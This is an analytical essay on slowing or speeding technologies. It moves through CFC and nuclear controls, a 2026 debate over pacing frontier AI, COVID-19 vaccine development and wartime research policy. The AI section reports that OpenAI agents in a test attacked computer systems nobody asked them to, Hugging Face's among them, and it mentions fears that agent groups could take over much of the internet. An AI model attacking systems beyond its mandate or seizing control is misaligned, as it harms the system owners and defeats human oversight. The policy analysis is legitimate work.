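Bans can also outlive the reasons for them. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it applied even to later designs meant to be quiet, and it was still in force fifty years later. A rule can instead become too weak, as the California bill's $100 million threshold might have done. Regular reviews and expiry dates would help with both problems.

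Biologists once managed to keep a restriction temporary. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met the following year to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the US government issued guidelines, which it relaxed over the next few years as the experiments proved safer than many people had feared. But the scientists had few commercial rivals at the time, and most of them depended on public grants that the government could withhold.

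### Ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons

Business & Finance argues that a pause on AI should rest on more than speculation about harm. It mentions two of Thomas Midgley's inventions that governments eventually banned: leaded petrol and Freon, a brand of CFC refrigerant. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries almost entirely stopped making CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

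Several things made CFCs easier to restrict than most technologies. Relatively few companies made them, and those companies could develop substitutes, so people kept their refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol limited trade with countries that stayed out, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. They found that emissions of one banned chemical had started rising again after 2012 and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions later fell.

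Governments acted on CFCs only after scientists had identified the danger to the ozone layer, and they had time to wait because the damage built up slowly. Even so, CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully until about the 2060s.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case because they have no harmless substitute. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and alliances that protected countries without their own nuclear weapons probably helped limit the spread. Nuclear bombs also need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be tracked by inspectors. The treaty is selective, because members may still build reactors.

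The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the countries that already had nuclear weapons from building more. The world's stockpile kept growing and reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but later withdrew.

AI resembles nuclear weapons more than CFCs. Advanced chips are scarce and few companies can make them, so governments could track them somewhat as they track uranium. However, holding back AI may mean losing some of its civilian benefits, while a country can give up nuclear weapons and still have cheap electricity and modern medicine. AI developers also keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, whereas a bomb still needs several kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

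### The dispute over AI's pace in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster. Second, during a test in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

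His essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase he uses to mean giving safety work time to keep up without halting progress. He proposes that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. This is close to Bostrom's argument for pausing late, but Amodei wants to slow down before models become critically dangerous, and Bostrom's pause would often come after that.

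Other AI executives expressed support, with reservations. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they developed. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* reports that Altman had also told employees he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate.

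President Donald Trump refused. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also criticized the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

Both reactions point to a difficulty in Amodei's plan. He estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An agreement among American companies alone would therefore delay the most advanced AI by about a year at most, which is the low end of what he wants. Keeping advanced chips from China and protecting American models from theft could buy more time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports both. But export controls give China a reason to distrust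 an American call for restraint. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Companies would have to wait 60–90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

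A waiting period limits how quickly AI can improve itself. If each generation has to wait before helping to build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, even if training takes no time. The limit would matter much less while training takes months, because developers could keep using the older model in the meantime.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year, and exempts safety research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters comparison of this wait with the much longer one that Amodei wants in law. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have had access similar to that of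 employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

Critics think this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI altogether. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management can make the risks acceptable and argues that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead pushes others to go faster. The Bulgarian news site Actualno notes in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Anthropic sold shares to the public and released two new frontier models in November. Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in the rules it proposes, though it would also bear some of their costs.

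An AI law became somewhat more likely after the November elections. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders want AI legislation, but Trump could veto it. Until there is a law or an agreement, each company can slow only its own work. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google continues at that rate, Anthropic's six-week delay will hold back the most advanced AI by six weeks only if Anthropic was at least six weeks ahead.

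## Waiting for an identified threat before speeding up

Slowing a dangerous technology and building defences against it in advance both depend on forecasts. Waiting to respond until a threat has been identified avoids most of them. This just-in-time approach gets support from an observation by Nielsen, who is tempted by it but doesn't adopt it. He notes that people can often tell whether a current technology makes them safer, as better aircraft engineering does, but that it is much harder to say what a new one will do over several decades.

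A visible threat also gives researchers a definite problem and a way to check their answers. The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 could be run only once the virus was spreading. About 43,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo. Of the 170 who fell ill during the period the trial counted, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

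Waiting can save money too. Suppose there are 20 possible dangers, two of which will happen, and nobody knows which two. Preparing a defence against each of them costs $1 billion, or $20 billion in all. Building a defence in a hurry costs five times as much, but society has to build only two, for $10 billion. Waiting is then cheaper unless the delay causes more than $5 billion of extra damage per danger that happens. A serious pandemic causes far more damage than that, and some defences, such as air filters, work against several dangers at once. Waiting is therefore most likely to save money when the possible dangers are numerous, individually unlikely and slow to do harm.

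### What counts as an identified threat

A threat is specific enough to respond to when people know its cause, have evidence that it is near, and have a technical remedy within reach. COVID-19 met these conditions by late January 2020. Scientists had sequenced the virus, it was spreading in several countries, and vaccine makers could build on research into related viruses.

A government can identify a threat and still lack the science it needs to respond, as happened with AIDS. By 1984 scientists knew that a virus caused the disease, and thousands of people already had it. The US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than forty years later there is still no vaccine. Drug combinations that control the infection arrived in the mid-1990s.

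Deciding when a threat is near enough to act on also takes judgement. In early 2025 astronomers estimated about a 3% chance that a newly discovered asteroid would hit Earth in 2032. Within weeks, better measurements had cut the estimate to almost zero, so nobody had to build a spacecraft to deflect it. If the asteroid had been on course to hit Earth, waiting for better measurements would have left less time to build one.

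### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting gives people more information, but they may have less power to use it. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, when it would still be easy to change. By the time the effects are plain, people have often built so much around the technology that it is hard to control.

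When the United States began to take lead out of petrol in the 1970s, refineries relied on lead and many older engines needed it. The country didn't finish until 1996. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, along with technical skill, as requirements for such a change. Political support may be hard to find once many people earn their living from a technology.

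The dilemma matters most when the remedy is to change or remove the technology that causes the harm. Waiting is less risky when a society can protect itself by adding a defence, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines, which did not require dismantling an industry.

Collingridge wanted people to design technologies and institutions so that mistakes would be easy to correct, for instance by not depending on a single design. He didn't think better forecasting was the answer. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation cite him far more often than they engage with his arguments. His advice would help a society that plans to wait for a threat, but the society would have to follow it from the start, before it had identified one.

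### The lead-time condition

Threat response works only if

warning time + tolerable time > lead time

Warning time runs from the decision to respond until the harm begins. Tolerable time is how long the society can then bear the harm. Lead time includes manufacturing and distribution as well as research, since a vaccine protects nobody until people receive it. The table applies the condition to some made-up cases.

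| Threat | Warning time | Tolerable time | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising sea that will flood a city | 20 years | 10 years | 15 years | 15 years to spare |
| Fast pandemic | 4 weeks | 20 weeks | 50 weeks | 26 weeks late |
| Asteroid that would kill everyone, seen early | 20 years | none | 10 years | 10 years to spare |
| Weapon that kills everyone, with no warning | none | none | 10 years | 10 years late |

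In the pandemic, infections start at 100 and double every week, so it takes 20 weeks to reach about 100 million, the most the society can bear. If precautions stretch the doubling time to two weeks, it takes 40 weeks, and the vaccine is only 6 weeks late. Australia and New Zealand gained time in 2020 by closing their borders, and both kept deaths low until they had vaccines.

Society can't bear any of the harm from a single irreversible catastrophe while it develops a defense, so the warning has to come early enough to provide all the time it needs. Telescopes can give that much warning of an asteroid, but people who build a weapon in secret won't announce it ten years ahead. A society that waits to identify such a weapon before speeding up would need luck to have a defense ready in time.

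The condition makes success look all or nothing, which is true of preventing extinction but not of preventing most other harms. A vaccine that arrives 26 weeks late still protects people who have not yet caught the disease. How much harm to tolerate is also partly a moral question, and the people who decide may not be the ones harmed.

### Vaccines against COVID-19

China publicly shared the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 12 January 2020. *What Drives Innovation* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2021) reports that the fastest vaccine development until then had taken four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Even the summer of 2021 seemed an optimistic date for a COVID-19 vaccine.

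| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Researchers inject messenger RNA (mRNA) into mice, whose cells make the protein it encodes |
| 2005 | Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman show how to alter mRNA so that it causes less inflammation |
| 2017 | Scientists publish a way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape it has before infection |
| 12 January 2020 | China shares the new virus's sequence |
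| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May 2020 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July 2020 | The final large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines begin |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 11 and 18 December 2020 | The United States authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines |

Britain authorised a vaccine 325 days after China shared the sequence. Moderna needed only 64 of those days to design its vaccine, make a batch and inject the first volunteer. Most of the remaining time went on testing. Designing and making a vaccine instantly would have saved only about two months.

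They could design it so quickly because much of the work was already done. Both vaccines carry mRNA instructions for the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, and both use the 2017 method of stabilising it. Scientists had studied coronavirus spikes because of SARS, which broke out in 2002, and MERS, which appeared in 2012, and that research also helped prepare them for the next threat.

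Karikó struggled for years to get grants for her work on mRNA, which was not aimed at coronaviruses. IFP's opinion piece *American science should take a lot more risks* blames a funding system that made it hard for her to pursue her ideas. An emergency programme in 2020 could not have made up for those years.

A technique many decades old also produced a vaccine quickly, though. The Chinese company Sinopharm grew the virus and killed it chemically, and China approved the resulting vaccine at the end of December 2020, only a few weeks after the first mRNA vaccines were approved elsewhere. It seemed to protect people less well than they did. Without mRNA, the world would probably still have had vaccines in about a year, but they would have been less effective.

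The pandemic also sped up the testing. A vaccine trial can't end until enough volunteers have caught the disease, and in the autumn of 2020 they caught it quickly. The same trial for a rarer disease might have taken years.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was a joint programme of the US health and defence departments. It began with nearly $10 billion, and common estimates of its eventual cost are around $18 billion. It supported six vaccines, two of each of three kinds, so that the failure of one technique or one company wouldn't end the whole effort. If each vaccine had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was 88%. The chances were not fully independent, because all six vaccines targeted the spike protein.

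The government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. In peacetime a company would normally wait for the trial results, because a factory for a failed vaccine is worth little. Pfizer refused government money for development but accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Agarwal and Gaule compare such contracts to crowdfunding, in which early backers get the first products at a good price.

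The programme's cost was easy to justify once the pandemic had begun. If the pandemic reduced America's annual output of about $21 trillion by 3%, the loss was about $1.7 billion a day. The programme would pay for itself by ending those losses 11 days sooner, even without counting the lives saved.

It is harder to say how much time the programme saved. Agarwal and Gaule followed 222 candidate vaccines and found that American and Chinese ones progressed about two months faster on average than those from other countries. They think early government support may explain the difference. But their measures include the month each candidate first appeared on a World Health Organization list. Warp Speed didn't exist until May, so it can't explain any lead before then. American companies may simply have been more experienced.

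Economists writing for VoxEU during the pandemic thought the wide range of independent responses was probably better than a centrally directed programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vaccine development partly supports this view. No single planner chose BioNTech, Oxford University and Sinopharm to do this work. But Warp Speed then picked six candidates from the many independent groups had started, and gave them money that most of those groups could not have raised.

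About 1.9 million people had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2020, according to official counts, and hardly anyone had been vaccinated. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths over the following year. The response therefore met the lead-time condition for the people vaccines saved, but not for those who had already died. Vaccines reached poor countries later because rich ones had bought most of the early doses.

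### What it takes to move researchers

Responding to threats as they arise depends on scientists being able to change direction quickly. The economist Kyle Myers tested this with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Like Azoulay's team, he compared equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers and their work moved closer to the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years (Myers 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*).

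Myers also found that the closeness of a topic to scientists' existing work affected whether they applied much more than the money on offer did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the closest 1% of scientists had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. From these choices, Myers estimated that a scientist would change direction by 30% only if they expected to receive about $4 million, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

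At that price, moving 1,000 scientists would take $4 billion, about a tenth of the NIH's 2020 budget. A government could find that much in an emergency, and the money would pay for research as well as the change of topic. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The effect is short-lived, which matters little in a two-year crisis but does matter to a government that wants a lasting group of coronavirus experts.

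Researchers responded to COVID-19 much faster than these estimates would suggest. Agarwal and Gaule counted 1,433 new clinical trials for it in 2020, and nearly half of all trials started worldwide that April were for COVID-19. They compared this with the pattern across 75 other diseases, where a disease twice as important (measured by deaths, with deaths in richer countries counting for more) attracts only about 35% more trials. The number of trials this pattern predicts for COVID-19 depends on how deadly researchers expected it to be.

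| Share of infected people assumed to die | Deaths if the virus spreads unchecked | Trials predicted | Actual trials, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 million | 74 | 19 |
| 0.5% | 27 million | 150 | 10 |
| 1% | 53 million | 202 | 7 |

Universities, hospitals and other public bodies ran about 70% of the COVID-19 trials and were more likely than companies to start one, so money was not the main reason for the switch. Many researchers wanted to help, and many had little else to do, because universities had closed laboratories to everything but COVID-19 work. Switching was also easier than in Myers's cases, because a hospital that already runs drug trials can give a familiar drug to a new group of patients without becoming expert in a new field. Only about 12% of the trials had sponsors who had recently run a trial on respiratory infections.

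New trials for other diseases fell only slightly during the effort, while the total number of new trials rose by 38%. From April to December, trials for other diseases were about 5% below the same months of 2019, and Agarwal, in *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation*, puts the fall over the whole year at under 2%. These figures exclude laboratory research and older trials that stopped recruiting patients. They also count a trial with 50 patients the same as Britain's RECOVERY trial, which had recruited over 11,500 by June 2020.

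Other threats may not attract the same effort. The Economics Observatory suggests that a new disease may be unusually attractive to researchers because nobody has used up the good ideas and no existing drugs compete with new ones. The scale of the threat also matters. In the first year after the SARS, Ebola and Zika outbreaks, Agarwal and Gaule found only a handful of trials for each, often fewer than two.

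### Quick projects and better ones

When many researchers rush in, they may also choose the wrong projects. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives an example in which whichever treatment comes first has its full value, 10 for a vaccine or 6 for a drug. The second is worth half as much as it would have been if it came first, because the first has already removed part of the problem. Society should want the vaccine first, since the total is then 13 (10 + 3) rather than 11 (6 + 5).

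Suppose each company working on the vaccine has a 1% chance of finding it each month, and each company working on the drug has a 2% chance. With a discount rate of 0.5% a month, their formulas imply that one or two companies would start with the vaccine. With three, each would do better by switching to the drug, even though society would still be better off with all of them on the vaccine. A company with many rivals has little chance of making the second discovery, so it wants to make the first one, and the drug is quicker. A crisis makes this worse by attracting more companies.

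The record of early 2020 fits the theory. Vaccines made up 46% of new COVID-19 projects in a database of drug development before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and 19% from then until mid-June. The number of vaccine projects kept growing at about the same rate, but other projects grew much faster, especially tests of existing drugs. Many of the newcomers had never worked on vaccines, but the share of experienced companies choosing a vaccine also fell, from 76% before 11 March to 51% afterwards.

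Bryan and his co-authors estimate that a planner acting for society would have put 140 of the 347 projects into vaccines instead of 81. Racing explains only about a tenth of this gap. The rest comes from their assumption that an invention is worth 2.7 times as much to society as to the company that makes it, which leaves companies too little reason to take on expensive projects. Racing explains about a third of a smaller gap in the choice between new and existing drugs. They warn that the estimates rest on simplified assumptions, such as a race that ends with the first success.

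More vaccine projects might not have helped much, since several of the existing ones worked. Quick projects can also work very well. In June 2020, months before any vaccine was authorised, the RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid doctors had used for decades, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by up to a third.

A government that speeds up research by offering money to anyone who works on the threat may get too many easy projects. Bryan and colleagues find that paying companies to start vaccine work would correct the balance for less than half the cost of promising a large reward to whoever succeeds. Warp Speed was roughly this kind of policy, but their data stop in June 2020, before its money had much effect. Crises may also draw researchers away from problems with smaller rewards. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competitive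 markets put too much research into the areas with the highest returns.

### Preparedness after the emergency

After 2020, governments and charities tried to shorten the time needed to respond to the next pandemic. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days. At that speed, a vaccine would have been ready by late April in 2020. Meeting the goal would require prototype vaccines for the main families of viruses, tested in advance, and factories ready to switch to making a new vaccine.

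The United States has since cancelled a good deal of such work. In March 2025 the NIH ended a programme, begun in 2022, to find drugs against viruses that might cause pandemics. In May the health department withdrew awards of about $766 million to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. This is a poor reason to abandon them for emergencies, because they saved lives mainly by protecting people against severe COVID-19.

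Some funding continued. The department put $500 million into vaccines made from whole killed viruses, so it was partly switching to a different type of vaccine. Sinopharm's experience suggests that such vaccines can be ready quickly. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to give up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's influenza vaccine, about 7% of what the United States had withdrawn.

Broader cuts could matter too. In 2025 the NIH tried to limit what it pays universities for laboratories and other overheads. IFP says the limit would take $4 billion a year from biomedical research, but a federal judge blocked it. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization, which collects reports of outbreaks from around the world. Leaving may reduce the country's warning time while it is also giving up some ways to shorten its lead time.

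These decisions came about five years after the pandemic began. The 22 cancelled projects were worth roughly what a pandemic like COVID-19 would cost the American economy in seven hours, using the earlier assumption of a 3% loss. But the projects could prevent such losses only if a pandemic arrived while the work was still useful, whereas a government that cuts the budget saves the money immediately.

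## What wartime research achieved and what it displaced

Governments that want research done quickly often look back to the Second World War, as the planners of Operation Warp Speed did. In June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush and a few other senior American scientists told President Roosevelt that the country was badly short of modern weapons. Roosevelt set up a committee of eight to organise civilian research for defence. A year later he put it inside a larger agency run by Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The effort was a response to a threat, but it began about eighteen months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

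The OSRD spent about $536 million by 1946, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) puts this at 10 to 100 times what the whole federal government had previously been investing in research. By October 1941 the agency's projects already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists.

### How the agency worked

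For weapons research, small groups of scientists met military officers who knew what was going wrong in the field. They turned ideas from either side into proposals, each with a likely contractor, cost and duration. The committee voted on these every week and Bush made the final decision, immediately if the matter was urgent. In medicine, laboratories sent in their own proposals and panels of outside specialists graded them, which was an early large-scale use of peer review.

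An OSRD contractor promised to study a problem and report by a certain date, but could choose the method. Work usually began on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Most contracts were short, such as six months, and the OSRD extended them if the work was going well.

Patents caused more trouble. The agency at first wanted to decide who would own any invention it paid for, and several large companies refused to sign contracts. They feared the government would borrow their best people and then license the results to their competitors. Under the compromise, companies could patent what they invented, and the government could use it free for military purposes. The government generally kept the patents in medicine and atomic energy, and when it had paid for a whole new laboratory.

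When nobody knew which approach would work, the OSRD often paid for several at once. It backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, two of which had failed by early 1943. In the search for a malaria drug, its researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. By contrast, the OSRD put most radar work in a single laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), because the parts of a radar set depend closely on one another and the basic science was well understood. The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people and improved its designs step by step.

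The agency also helped get inventions into use. It found manufacturers for trial batches, and companies sent engineers to MIT to learn how to build each radar set. Scientists went to the front with new equipment because soldiers who tested it alone sometimes misused it and concluded it didn't work. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar, over five times what the OSRD spent on all its research.

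### Penicillin

In 1929 Alexander Fleming reported that a mould produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. He called it penicillin, but for about ten years hardly anyone tried to turn it into a drug. Then a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified it. They couldn't make enough to test it properly in people, and British drug companies were too busy with the war to help, so in 1941 Florey went to the United States.

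A US government farm laboratory already knew how to grow moulds in quantity. The head of the OSRD's medical committee, A. N. Richards, promised Florey his support, and the committee backed two ways of making penicillin. Chemists would work out the molecule's structure and make it artificially, while others would try to get more of it from the mould.

Bush and others at first expected the chemists to succeed, according to Gross and Sampat (2021) in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*. Some of the chemists promised results within months. But penicillin proved much harder to synthesize than they had thought, and nobody found a practical way to do it during the war. The chemists' work did help later researchers develop new kinds of penicillin in the 1950s.

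Growing the mould was mainly a production problem. The farm laboratory found that adding corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, greatly increased the yield. Pfizer, then a chemical manufacturer, had long used fermentation to make citric acid and could apply the same skills. Richards's committee gave reluctant companies evidence that the drug worked, passed information between them and arranged exemptions from competition law. The companies paid for most of their early work. Later another agency, the War Production Board, recruited about twenty companies and helped them get materials and build plants.

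The drug was so scarce at first that the companies let the committee decide who would receive it. Hospitals got it free in return for detailed reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. Treating one patient took about a million units, so dividing Gross and Sampat's production figures by a million gives the approximate number of patients the supply could treat.

| Date | Units produced per month | Patients this could treat |
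|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

The cost of treating one patient fell from about $200 to less than $10.

Trying both methods reportedly made some companies slow to build fermentation plants, which would have become worthless if chemists had succeeded in synthesizing penicillin. But the OSRD could not have known in 1941 which method to drop, and dropping the one its leaders thought less promising would have been a disaster.

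### Why research is different in a crisis

The usual argument for public funding is that companies do too little research because others get much of the benefit. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) argues that this still applies in a crisis but leaves out a good deal. The aim in a crisis is to end it quickly, and spending too much on research usually does far less harm than spending too little. Governments may therefore want to pay for overlapping projects and for building factories early, as Operation Warp Speed did.

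Suppose there are two ways to solve a problem. Each costs $10 million, takes a year and has a 50% chance of working. A government that tries one first, and the other only if the first fails, will spend $15 million on average. Trying both at once costs $20 million. The extra $5 million gets the solution a year sooner in a quarter of cases, when the first method fails and the second works. So trying both at once is worthwhile if a year's delay does more than $20 million of harm. A year's delay would do less harm than that for many peacetime problems, but for hardly any serious wartime ones.

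In their comparison of the war with COVID-19, Gross and Sampat describe four tradeoffs that a government has to settle in a crisis.

| Choice | For the first option | For the second option | What the OSRD mostly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose problems centrally, or let researchers propose them | A central agency can see all the needs, including those of factories and users | Researchers know more about what is feasible | Chose centrally, but took proposals in medicine |
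| Fund a few leading institutions, or many | Better work on average | More chance of an unusually good idea | Gave about 40% of the money to MIT and the California Institute of Technology |
| Let contractors own their patents, or share inventions freely | Companies contribute their best people | Inventions spread faster and cost less | Let most companies keep their patents |
| Move researchers to the crisis, or protect their existing work | The crisis ends sooner | Less other research is lost | Moved them, though many stayed in their own laboratories |

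Senator Harley Kilgore criticised the agency at the time for relying on elite institutions, which he thought excluded useful ideas and prolonged the war. He also objected that taxpayers would pay for inventions twice, first through the research contract and then through monopoly prices. Gross and Sampat think spreading the money widely makes sense when many researchers are capable of the work, the problem divides easily into parts and good results are easy to recognise. The search for malaria drugs met these conditions much better than radar research did.

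They are also cautious about applying the wartime model elsewhere. The OSRD worked mainly for the armed forces, which could say what they needed, buy it and order people to use it. Work on climate change has to suit households and companies worldwide, many of which own working equipment they don't want to replace. COVID-19 research also had many different users, and the politics were more divided than during the war. The research system has also grown. The US government's 2019 research budget was about 50 times the OSRD's peak annual spending, adjusted for inflation, so a new agency would have to fit in with many existing ones.

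One weakness of the historical evidence is that much of it comes from the people who ran the OSRD, some of whom had strong views about what should follow it. Still, Gross and Sampat think it could be useful for a government to have an agency ready to coordinate research in a crisis. In an article on the wartime model, they point out that the United States had no equivalent of Warp Speed for COVID-19 tests, treatments or safety in schools.

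### More patents but less efficient factories

The wartime programme's effects lasted for decades. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) tracks patenting from 1930 to 1970 in "clusters", each consisting of one technology in one county, and compares them by the share of their 1940s patents that came from OSRD contracts. Clusters with and without this funding had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded ones were producing 40–50% more patents a year than those with none.

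In the county where MIT had its radar laboratory, patents in electronics rose almost thirtyfold during the war. They fell afterwards, but by 1960 they were ten times their prewar level. The growth in clusters that received wartime funding came largely from companies and inventors who had not taken part in the war effort, including some who moved there to be near others in the same field. Later government funding helped but doesn't seem to have been essential.

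The OSRD chose places where it expected good work, and some might have grown quickly anyway. The similar prewar trends make this less likely but can't rule it out, because the promise of microwave electronics became clear only around 1940.

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks that mobilisation as a whole set American industry back. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025), he measures total factor productivity, which is how much factories produce from a given amount of labour and capital:

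productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

On this measure, US manufacturing productivity grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 and then fell by 1.40% a year until 1948, according to Field (2023) in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. By 1948 it was about 9% lower than in 1941, whereas at the earlier rate it would have been about 24% higher. Field compares 1941 with 1948 because both were close to normal peacetime years. Barely 5% of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941. The fall was steeper during the war, at 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945.

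Factories had to make goods they had never made before, and they often hoarded scarce materials or stood idle waiting for them. Workers got much faster at making each weapon, but a factory that had learned to build one bomber efficiently might then have to start again with a new model, and after the war it needed neither skill. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24, but it was also a much better aircraft. Because no ordinary buyer ever chose between them, nobody can say exactly how much of the price difference was improvement and how much was inflation.

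Field's result depends partly on how he counts wartime factories. In his figures, capital grew by 6.75% a year, which takes about two percentage points off productivity growth. If half of that new capital had no peacetime use and he left it out, productivity would have fallen by only about 0.4% a year. But output per hour, which doesn't depend on the capital figures, hardly grew over the seven years, after strong progress in the 1930s.

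Robert Gordon disagrees with Field and has argued that mobilisation laid the foundations for postwar growth. Field (2017) tries to refute that claim in *Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*. Hugh Rockoff, introducing a set of essays on Field's book in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, calls the book persuasively argued.

Field's findings are compatible with those of Gross and Sampat because Field studies how efficiently factories worked in 1948, while Gross and Sampat count patents in particular fields and places up to 1970. Skill in building a particular bomber lost its value when production stopped, but knowledge of microwaves was still useful in civilian communications. Research was also a small part of the war effort, so it could do a lot of good without offsetting the disruption to factories.

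Comparing clusters also can't show whether the war increased invention overall. Suppose that, without the war, two clusters would each have produced 100 patents in 1970. With the war, the one that received OSRD money produces 116 and the other only 80. The first has 45% more patents than the second, the difference Gross and Sampat found, yet the two together produce 196 instead of 200. Gross and Sampat also found that American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies the OSRD had funded. This suggests that the country gained in those fields, though part of the gap may have arisen because other countries were recovering from the war. The finding provides little evidence about the fields the OSRD did not fund.

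Gross and Sampat suggest that wartime research may be important to understanding the long boom after the war, whereas Field thinks most of the boom's foundations were already in place by 1941.

### Fields that lost researchers

The war accelerated technology unevenly. Radar received 26% and rockets 21% of roughly $400 million in contracts for weapons research, most of them from 1943 onwards. Submarine warfare, radio countermeasures and fuzes that exploded shells near their targets brought the total to 69%. Associations of mathematicians and biologists complained that the agency had overlooked them.

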